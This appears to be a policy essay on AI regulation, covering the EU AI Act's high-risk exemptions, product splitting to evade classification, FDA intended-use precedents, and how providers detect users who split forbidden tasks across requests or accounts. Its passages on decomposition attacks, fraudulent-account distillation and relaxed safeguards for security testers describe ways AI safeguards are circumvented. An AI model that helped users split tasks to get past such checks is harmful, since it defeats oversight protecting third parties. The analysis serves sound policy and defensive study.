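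If a provider presents a general-purpose chatbot as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's website shows a recruiter using the chatbot to rank applicants.

None of this applies yet. In July 2026 lawmakers adopted the Commission's proposed delay, partly because the technical standards were late. As of October 2026 only one of those standards had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The rules for Annex III uses now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028.

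The guidelines could also still change. The Commission took comments until July 23 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. By early December, it apparently had not done so. Like the guidelines on banned practices, the final version won't bind the courts.

### The exemptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) of the act lets a provider treat a system whose purpose is on the list as not high-risk if the system does only one of four kinds of work.

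- A narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned documents into text or finding duplicates.
- Improving work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a written decision. The outcome has to stay materially the same.
- Looking for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher whose grades are out of line with earlier ones. The system may not replace or influence the finished assessment without proper human review.
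- A task that prepares for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that apply to a claim for benefits without evaluating the claim.

The reasoning is that such systems don't materially influence the decision about a person. A system that profiles people can't use any of the exemptions. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as reliability, health or performance at work.

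Without exemptions like these, a calendar program that books job interviews would need much the same paperwork as software that rejects applicants. But the exemptions also give providers a reason to divide their products, because providers decide where one system ends and the next begins. A program that reads, files and scores CVs is high-risk as a single product. A provider that sells it as three products can claim that two are exempt and do the costly compliance work only for the third.

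That could leave the most important faults unexamined. If the module that reads CVs doesn't recognize foreign degrees, the scoring module will rank immigrants too low, no matter how carefully the provider has tested it.

### A hiring system in parts and together

The example below is an invented hiring product with four modules. Each module's classification follows a matching example in the Commission's draft or, if there is none, the draft's reasoning.

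| Module | Sold alone | Sold as part of the whole product |
|---|---|---|
| Reads CVs and puts jobs, dates and degrees in a table | Exempt: it changes the format of the data | High-risk: the score depends on its output |
| Files the CVs in a database | Exempt: it only organizes information | High-risk if it decides which CVs recruiters see first, otherwise probably exempt |
| Scores candidates from 0 to 100 | High-risk: it evaluates people | High-risk |
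| Drafts letters | Exempt if it only confirms that an application has arrived | High-risk if it rejects everyone who scores below 60 |

The right-hand column follows from the draft's most important sentence on splitting: "split architectures are assessed as a whole". If several AI systems have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence a decision about someone, the European Commission counts them as one system. A module then loses an exemption it would have had by itself. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, for example if one agent reads CVs, another compares them and a third books interviews with the best five candidates.

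Functions stay exempt if they are separable and don't feed into or structure the outputs that influence the decision. For example, a module that sends every applicant a thank-you message with their name stays exempt, because removing it would not affect anyone's chances.

The provider also can't avoid the rules by requiring a recruiter to approve each rejection. In the Commission's view, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. It can help show that a task is only preparatory, but the task itself has to be minor. One of the draft's examples is a background check that sorts applicants by risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but applicants whom the software has marked "high risk" may be ruled out before anyone opens their files.

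The Commission's approach combines a documented purpose with a test of effect, much as tax courts do when they treat the steps of a deal as one transaction. It works well for the invented product because the seller designed the modules to fit together, and its manuals will show that. It is less clear about tools that help a recruiter choose without giving a score. The Commission exempts a searchable CV database, but it classes as high-risk a tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, searches online profiles and the agency's own CVs, and returns a shortlist. Yet a recruiter who searches the exempt database for accountants with five years' experience also gets a shortlist.

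### When providers classify their own products

A provider that claims an exemption assesses its own system, writes down its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. It doesn't need anyone to approve the claim before the product goes on sale. Authorities can later ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and order the provider to comply. They can also fine the provider if they find it misclassified the system to get around the rules. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small ones.

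The maximum fine may be too low to deter a small company. In an invented example, a company with a turnover of €10 million sells the hiring product. Complying with the high-risk rules would cost €300,000. Dividing the product and calling the parts exempt would cost €40,000 in engineering and €60,000 in lost sales, saving the company €200,000. An authority that caught the company could fine it up to €300,000 and make it spend another €300,000 on complying. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected cost is €60,000, and the company still expects to gain €140,000 by dividing the product. To remove the gain, the authority would have to catch more than one such company in three. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of €300 million and would probably be more careful.

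Penalizing only deliberate misclassification also means that authorities must again establish intent. A provider with a plausible written assessment can say it made an honest mistake. The public register should help, because authorities, customers and rivals can see who has claimed an exemption. An inspector could start with sellers that have registered several exempt hiring tools whose files fit together.

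The same worry about self-assessment has come up in the EU's rules for the most capable models. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urges the EU to build the capacity to check what AI developers declare about themselves.

A provider can also change the description instead of the product. It might call its score a "completeness rating", or say that the software merely sorts CVs. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of high risk, but sorting can mean filing by job as well as ranking by merit. Under the draft guidelines, some labels do not settle the classification. They treat marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" as a judgment, not a narrow procedural task. Software that selects business proposals is outside the list, unless in practice it selects the self-employed people who wrote them.

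Other distinctions will be easier to exploit. A program that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter supplies the qualifications, but high-risk if the program generates them. A provider could have the program suggest ten qualifications and ask the recruiter to click "accept", then claim that a person had chosen them. The Commission should dismiss that claim for the same reason it disregards a formal approval of each rejection.

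When a listed purpose includes a technique, a provider can sometimes avoid the limit by changing the technique instead of the label. Software that follows a suspect through a city by comparing faces or gaits with a database counts as remote biometric identification, but software that tracks the suspect's red scarf doesn't, because a scarf isn't biometric data. Both programs put the person under surveillance, although other parts of the list may cover police use of the second. This kind of purpose limit shares a weakness with interface limits, since a different method can achieve the same result.

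### When the customer joins the parts

Suppose an employer buys only the module that reads CVs. For each applicant, the module produces a table of years of experience, highest degree level and months without work. The employer writes a spreadsheet formula that gives ten points for each year of experience and fifteen for each degree level, and subtracts one for each month without work. An applicant with four years of experience, a level-two degree and a 14-month gap gets 40 + 30 − 14 = 56 points. The employer rejects everyone below 60.

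The applicant was rejected because of a score, and it is unclear whether any high-risk AI system produced it. The module only extracted facts. The spreadsheet applied a formula that a person wrote, so it is arguably not an AI system, since the act covers software that infers how to generate its outputs. The Commission could say that scoring was part of the module's intended purpose if the seller's manual had suggested the formula, but the employer came up with it alone.

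Article 25 of the act is meant for customers like this one. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. This also applies to general-purpose systems, so an employer who tells a chatbot to rank applicants, against the chatbot maker's clear and consistent instructions, could become the provider of a high-risk system. The law then applies to the person with the forbidden purpose, wherever the parts came from. It is unclear whether feeding a table into a spreadsheet changes the purpose of the module that made the table. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could clarify this.

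The employer may be unable to meet those duties, because it would have to document how the module works and manage its errors, and only the seller knows much about either. The July amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), require the first provider to help by handing over documentation, explaining known failures and giving access for tests. But it owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

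Nearly every seller has a reason to include that sentence. It is fair to a company that honestly sells an archive tool and doesn't want to support uses it has refused, but much less fair if the company knows that most of its customers use it to score applicants. The Commission already proposes to classify systems without regard to a bare disclaimer that contradicts the provider's marketing, and courts could read the exception in Article 25 the same way.

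The same amendments also address providers who deny a purpose. Since December 2, 2026, the act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to generate such material. Even without that purpose, a provider breaks the ban if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, users can get it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the forbidden purpose, which includes getting around its safeguards but not generating the material by accident.

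This division avoids much of the difficulty of proving what the provider wanted. A similar test for hiring would cover anyone selling modules that customers can predictably and easily turn into a scoring system. But ranking applicants is legal, and almost any language model can do it, so the test would bring nearly every model under the high-risk rules for employment. Lawmakers can accept such a broad test for abusive images because hardly anyone has a lawful reason to make them.

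### What medical devices show about intended use

US law has defined medical devices by their intended use since 1938. An armband that counts steps is an ordinary product if its maker sells it for fitness, but a medical device if the maker sells it to detect heart failure. Under its regulations, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for "objective intent", which it can infer from a company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it. Since 2021 the regulations have stated that a company's knowledge that doctors use an approved device for something else is not enough by itself to establish that the company intends that use.

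Doctors may legally use a device for a purpose the FDA hasn't approved or cleared. This is called off-label use, and Congress has forbidden the FDA to interfere with it as part of its control of devices. In general, the limit binds the company that sells the device, not the doctor who gives it a new purpose. Article 25 is stricter, since it turns a customer who does this into a provider. The difference is reasonable because doctors have training, a license to lose and a legal duty to the patient, while an employer who scores applicants needs no license and doesn't act on their behalf.

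Off-label use has also made it possible to split a device. In the mid-1980s a company called AcroMed twice asked the FDA to clear a set of plates and screws for use in the spine, and the FDA refused both times. AcroMed and a consultant then renamed the plates and the screws and filed a separate application for each, saying they were for the long bones of the arms and legs. The FDA cleared them in 1986, and surgeons put them in spines. About 2,300 lawsuits over such screws followed. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that patients couldn't sue the consultant under state law for deceiving the FDA, because policing such deception was the FDA's job.

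If the FDA had assessed the plates and screws together, it would have recognized the device it had just refused. But many surgeons found the screws useful, and in 1998 the FDA moved them into a less strictly regulated class for some spinal conditions. A fully effective ban in 1986 would therefore have delayed a treatment that the FDA later accepted.

A later case shows that prosecutors can prove a hidden purpose. In 2006 the company Acclarent got clearance for a small device to keep a sinus opening clear after surgery. Doctors were supposed to fill it with saline, but the company had designed it to release a steroid and promoted it for that. In 2016 a jury convicted two executives of misdemeanors but acquitted them of fraud, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2023. The prosecutors had design records, sales training and witnesses from inside the company, which is much more evidence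 than an investigator would have against an employer with a spreadsheet.

Promotion is difficult to use as evidence in the United States because the Constitution protects speech. In 2012 another appeals court overturned the conviction of a salesman who had promoted a drug for an unapproved use. The court in the Acclarent case allowed promotional statements as evidence of what the device was for, but companies will keep contesting this.

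US law also offers a compromise for products with several modules. Since 2016 the FDA has had to leave certain software functions unregulated even if they are part of a medical product. But when it reviews the regulated functions, it may examine how the others affect them. Under a similar rule, the hiring product's CV reader would stay exempt, but regulators could test whether its mistakes distort the scores. That would cost the provider less than treating every module as high-risk, and the testing would still find the problem with foreign degrees.

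### What purpose limits cost

Purpose limits can discourage lawful work. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the exemptions narrowly, so a cautious company may withdraw a harmless filing tool rather than argue about whether it influences hiring. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and calls the July amendments "more cosmetic than real". The postponement gives companies more time, but they still must work out which of their products are on the list.

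Careful wording can reduce this drawback. A researcher who wants to know whether a model ranks women below men has to make it score CVs. A ban on scoring applicants would stop the study, but a ban on using scores to select applicants would not. The second ban, which limits purpose, is milder here because it allows the researcher's use and forbids the recruiter's, even though both send the model the same requests.

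Enforcing a limit on purpose, however, means asking people why they want something. A provider's brochures may show its purpose, but the only evidence of a customer's purpose may be in private messages, and investigators who read an employer's messages will also read a good deal about job applicants. Some people have lawful reasons that they would prefer not to explain. A lawyer may be preparing a defense, or a woman may be trying to find out whether the man outside her house is a former partner. Dishonest users can enter any purpose they like on a form, so their answers are useful mainly as later evidence that they lied.

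A provider could ask users about their purpose only when a set of requests would add up to a forbidden result. Most users would then never be asked, but the provider would miss those who split a forbidden task into requests that all look ordinary.

Selective enforcement may be harder to prevent. Suppose 10,000 employers in a country rank applicants with chatbots without meeting the high-risk rules, and the authority can investigate 20 a year. An employer has, on average, a one in 500 chance of being investigated each year, and the authority's choice of whom to investigate matters more than the wording of the law. Officials might choose companies that have annoyed the government, or small firms without lawyers, much as American tax agents once pursued shopkeepers because drug cases took longer. A rule with a number in it would make unequal treatment easier to see, though it would not give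 the authority more staff.

An authority could choose some cases at random and publish its reasons for dropping others. Random inspections would also show how common violations are, which complaints can't, because rejected applicants rarely know that a spreadsheet was used to reject them. But private providers that enforce their own purpose limits have no general duty to choose cases at random or to publish their reasons for dropping them.

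## Who can see the whole task

A provider that questions users only when their requests add up to something forbidden has to see those requests and recognize that they belong together. Every test that combines steps depends on someone who can do this. US banks can add up a customer's cash because they record who brings it in, and the European Commission can assess a divided hiring system as a whole because one seller's manuals describe all the modules. Someone who splits a task between requests to a general-purpose model may leave records with several companies, and often none of them has the full set.

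### What each party can observe

The landlord who broke a ban on tenant screening by splitting the task into three small requests sent them directly to the AI provider. Suppose instead that a rental agency's employee makes the same requests, for incomes, references and a sorted table, through office software. The software is built on the provider's model, which runs on a cloud company's servers.

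| Who | What they can observe | What they usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to its models, and the account that pays for them | Which of the software company's users sent them, and what happened to the answers |
| Cloud host | Traffic to the models it hosts, often from several developers | Requests that go through another host or straight to a developer |
| Software company | Its own users and the order of their requests | What the same people do with other products |
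| Regulator | Published terms, registrations, complaints and incident reports | Everyday requests |
| Investigator after the event | The result, and any records that companies still have | Records that companies have deleted |

The provider receives all three requests, but they arrive under the software company's account, among thousands from other offices. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a business can attach a stable code for each end user to its requests, scrambled so that it contains no personal information. OpenAI recommends the codes but doesn't require them. If a business leaves them out, the whole organization can lose access because of one person's suspicious activity, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. Even with the codes, OpenAI relies on the business to stop a blocked user from opening a new account. The provider also can't see what people do with an answer,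 which is a weakness of the classifiers in OpenAI's Pentagon contract too.

A cloud company that hosts several developers' models could in principle connect steps that no single developer sees together. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) normally keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, keeps only what a classifier has flagged for most OpenAI models, and shares neither with the developers. As recently as June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that customers had to let AWS pass their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Under the newer arrangement, one fewer company sees the data, but Anthropic can no longer compare it with the requests it receives directly.

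Regulators usually hear about a task after it has gone wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes incident reports in its 2026 brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* as coming after the event and typically going one way, from companies to authorities.

An investigator also arrives late, but knows the result and can work backward from it. In the rental case, an investigator would trace a rejected applicant's complaint to the table, and the table to the requests. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a similar case, in which OpenAI's staff found activity online that matched tactics one user had described. An investigator who starts from a known harm has far fewer innocent people to rule out than a provider watching everyone.

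When people download a model and run it themselves, no provider can observe what they do with it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveys 20 ways to govern models while people are using them and warns that rules relying only on large cloud companies would leave downloadable models ungoverned. An investigator might still find the files on the user's computer, but nobody could have connected the steps beforehand.

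### From one request to several providers

A provider can judge the rental agency's requests at five levels of aggregation, and each needs more data than the one before.

| Level | What it adds | Data it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One request | Catches an employee who asks outright which tenant to accept | The request, for a few seconds |
| One conversation | Connects the incomes, references and table if the employee asks for them in one sitting | The transcript so far |
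| One account | Connects steps taken on different days | Stored requests, for weeks or months |
| Linked accounts | Connects colleagues who each do a part | Identity documents, payment details or technical data that tie the accounts together |
| Several providers | Connects steps done with different companies' models | Records or warnings that competitors exchange |

In 2026 the largest providers moved up this table. OpenAI had been checking each interaction separately for business customers whose data it promises not to keep. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the same reason for storing data long enough to compare it across time and accounts.

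Linking accounts can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in any one of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect material for training their own models. The accounts had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 each on average, which might not look unusual for one busy customer. A typical prompt also looked harmless, but Anthropic noticed tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts. The rental agency's three requests would be much harder to connect, because they share no wording and nobody repeats them.

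Even a provider that links every account correctly sees only the part of a task done on its own platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI confirmed that an actor it had disrupted was the same one Anthropic had recently flagged.

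Moving up a level can also cause errors. If a provider treats everyone on one office network as a single user, it may combine an accountant's table of incomes with a recruiter's summary of references and wrongly conclude that somebody is screening tenants.

### Why a small error rate flags so many people

A hypothetical service has a million users, 100 of whom are splitting a forbidden task. Its software flags 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

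| Invented figures | Offenders | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The software correctly clears 99% of ordinary users, yet more than 99% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. If the service suspends everyone the software flags, it locks out 111 ordinary users for each offender. If employees instead spend 15 minutes reviewing each case, they need about 2,500 hours and read the requests of 9,999 innocent people. For half the flags to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one ordinary user in 11,000.

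A provider may not know its own error rate nearly that precisely. *SITO* (2026) reports tests of a commercial service that screens text for harm. In three of six categories, the service flagged none of the harmless English messages. But each category had fewer than 120 such messages, so the true rate of false flags could be as high as 3.2%, and at that rate only one flag in five would be correct.

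More evidence about each user helps the service flag people more accurately. Suppose the invented service runs a second test, with the same error rates, on everyone it has flagged. This leaves 81 offenders and about 100 ordinary users, so 45% of the remaining flags are correct. That assumes the two tests' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic. If one test wrongly flags a security researcher because of their questions, the other probably will too.

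In August 2026, Sun, Zhao and colleagues found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a provider that can't tell which requests belong together can block more misuse only by blocking more ordinary users. They conclude that an effective defense needs an additional measure, such as reliable ways to link identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers. Most remedies that companies and governments have tried do one of these things.

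### Identity checks

An identity check makes accounts easier to link and new ones harder to get. Someone who wanted 24,000 accounts would need many passports, or people willing to lend theirs. OpenAI began checking the IDs of developers who use its models through its programming interface in spring 2025, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025). Anthropic requires some users to show a physical government photo ID and may also require a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, but Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for example to review an appeal.

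Governments have considered requiring checks like these further up the supply chain. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would make US cloud companies verify their customers' identities, but it was still a proposal in March 2025. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions for exporting certain AI chips to China include identifying customers in countries such as Iran and Russia who use the chips remotely. Even with these checks, a cloud company may not know what a customer is doing with the chips.

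These checks can shut out more people than a bad classifier does. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a consumer credit product where about one applicant in nine could not complete the automated identity check, usually because they had lost access to an old email address. If the same share of the invented service's million users failed, about 111,000 people would lose access, eleven times as many as the classifier wrongly flagged. AI providers use different checks, so their failure rate could be much lower. But Anthropic refuses photocopies and digital IDs, and a blurry photograph is enough to fail. The photograph is a particular problem for blind people, who can't easily tell whether it is sharp. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people's experience with government services, participants asked for several equivalent ways to prove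 who they are. One participant had succeeded with the help of a trained agent on a video call, which costs a company more than an automated check does.

An identity check also reveals nothing about purpose. The rental agency's employee has a valid passport.

### Vetted access

Providers can reserve the strictest checks for people who want the riskiest capabilities. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes some of Claude's safeguards for security professionals, whose lawful work often resembles an attack. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers:

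- Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorized attempts to break into systems. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users each. The target is two weeks, but reviews are taking longer because of high demand.
- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government, and approves up to 25 users in each organization.

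OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak. Individuals need a physical security key for its lower tier, Blue, and can't apply for the higher one, Red. OpenAI forbids customers to resell access or build it into products for outsiders. Anthropic lets approved firms serve clients if they get a separate approval, for example if the firm's own staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work. Both sets of conditions let the provider know who is sending the requests.

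These programs reduce the harm that false alarms do to the professionals most likely to trigger them. They do less to detect splitting, because someone whose steps all look ordinary never needs to apply. They help against splitting mainly by letting a provider tighten the limits for everyone else without stopping approved security teams from working.

The burden falls mostly on small applicants. A testing firm that has no accreditation or similar proof can get Red Team Access only if it has been in business for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. An independent researcher can't get it at all. Mistakes can also be hard to undo. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing approved access through a technical fault and then failing the new identity check. One complaint doesn't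 show how often this happens, but a freelancer who loses access may also lose clients.

### Keeping records

A provider can't compare today's request with last week's if it has deleted last week's. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required conversations with its most capable models to be retained for 30 days, including those of previously exempt businesses, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of reviewers may open it, and each time they do, this is recorded in a log they can't alter.

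Many companies objected, especially in regulated industries. A bank or hospital may have promised its clients that no outsider would store their data. In August OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's policy. The customer keeps the content or holds the only keys to an encrypted copy. Software looks for patterns across requests and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any suspected misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that OpenAI had not yet published the technical details, so outsiders couldn't check its privacy claims. OpenAI has since begun using the system with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for approved security teams.

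Anthropic announced its own version in September, with storage in the customer's cloud account. The software sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate them. This suits a company worried about a stolen password or a dishonest employee, but if the managers are breaking a limit, they receive the warning about their own conduct. OpenAI's design avoids this by alerting OpenAI as well, but OpenAI can't tell a real offender from one of the 9,999 false alarms unless the customer chooses to share the content.

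Both designs protect privacy better than giving the provider a readable copy, though customers who choose their own storage pay their cloud company for it. Anthropic is letting eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without any data retention until its system is ready, so it can't compare their requests over time. Competition may have influenced that decision. A legal duty to keep records would stop providers from competing by keeping fewer, but it would also create large stores of private conversations that hackers and governments would want to read.

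How long providers keep records also matters. In May 2026, Ansari found that the default retention periods for monitoring abuse were 30 days at OpenAI and 90 at Google. If a task takes longer than the retention period, the provider's records may never contain all of it at once, and an investigator who learns of the harm after the period ends may find nothing. Longer retention helps with both problems but reduces the privacy of users who have done nothing wrong.

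### Sharing information between providers

Banks all report large cash transactions to one government office, but AI companies have no equivalent. The closest thing is a voluntary information-sharing agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). The forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have shared all three kinds of information and that the forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies.

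This could help providers recognize someone who develops a weapon with two companies' models. It is much less likely to expose the rental agency, since tenant screening is neither a flaw in a model nor a large-scale danger. Extending the agreement to limits on everyday uses would mean exchanging data about millions of ordinary customers, which would be hard to justify for smaller harms.

Competition law also discourages companies from sharing information about customers, because rivals who do so may look like a cartel. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists antitrust, liability and contracts as obstacles and calls for legal protection for companies that share in good faith. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests copying a 2015 US law that exempts the exchange of information about cybersecurity threats from antitrust rules.

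An exemption would not prevent mistakes from spreading. Suppose three providers each wrongly flag 1% of ordinary users, their mistakes are unrelated, and each blocks anyone the others have flagged. About 3% of ordinary users would then lose access to all three. Providers could avoid most of this by treating another provider's flag only as a reason to review the account.

### Liability for whoever joins the steps

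The person who combines the steps nearly always knows that they belong together. A law could hold whoever assembles a forbidden result responsible for it, wherever the pieces came from. The AI Act does something like this when it gives a provider's duties to a customer who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. Contracts can offer a weaker version, as AWS's terms do by making customers responsible for what they and their users put into the models and generate with them.

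Liability doesn't require monitoring ordinary users or excluding anyone in advance, but somebody has to discover the result and prove who assembled it. If authorities catch few offenders, only a very large penalty deters the others, and a small agency would go bankrupt before paying it.

Lawmakers can extend liability to suppliers who had reason to know of a customer's prohibited use. US export guidance takes this approach to advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. A supplier risks enforcement if it ignores signs that a customer will use its chips to train AI models for a Chinese company. For AI services, such a rule would give a software company a reason to ask why a rental agency keeps making tables of applicants' incomes. But it could also discourage companies from looking, since a company that keeps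 no records can more easily say it didn't know. Requiring companies to keep basic records would weaken that excuse.

When an AI agent joins the steps, the person who set it to work may not know which steps it took. The law could still hold that person responsible for the result. This would encourage people to supervise their agents, but it would be harsh on someone whose agent did something nobody could have predicted. A person who ran every step on a downloaded model can also be held liable, if an investigator traces the harm to them.
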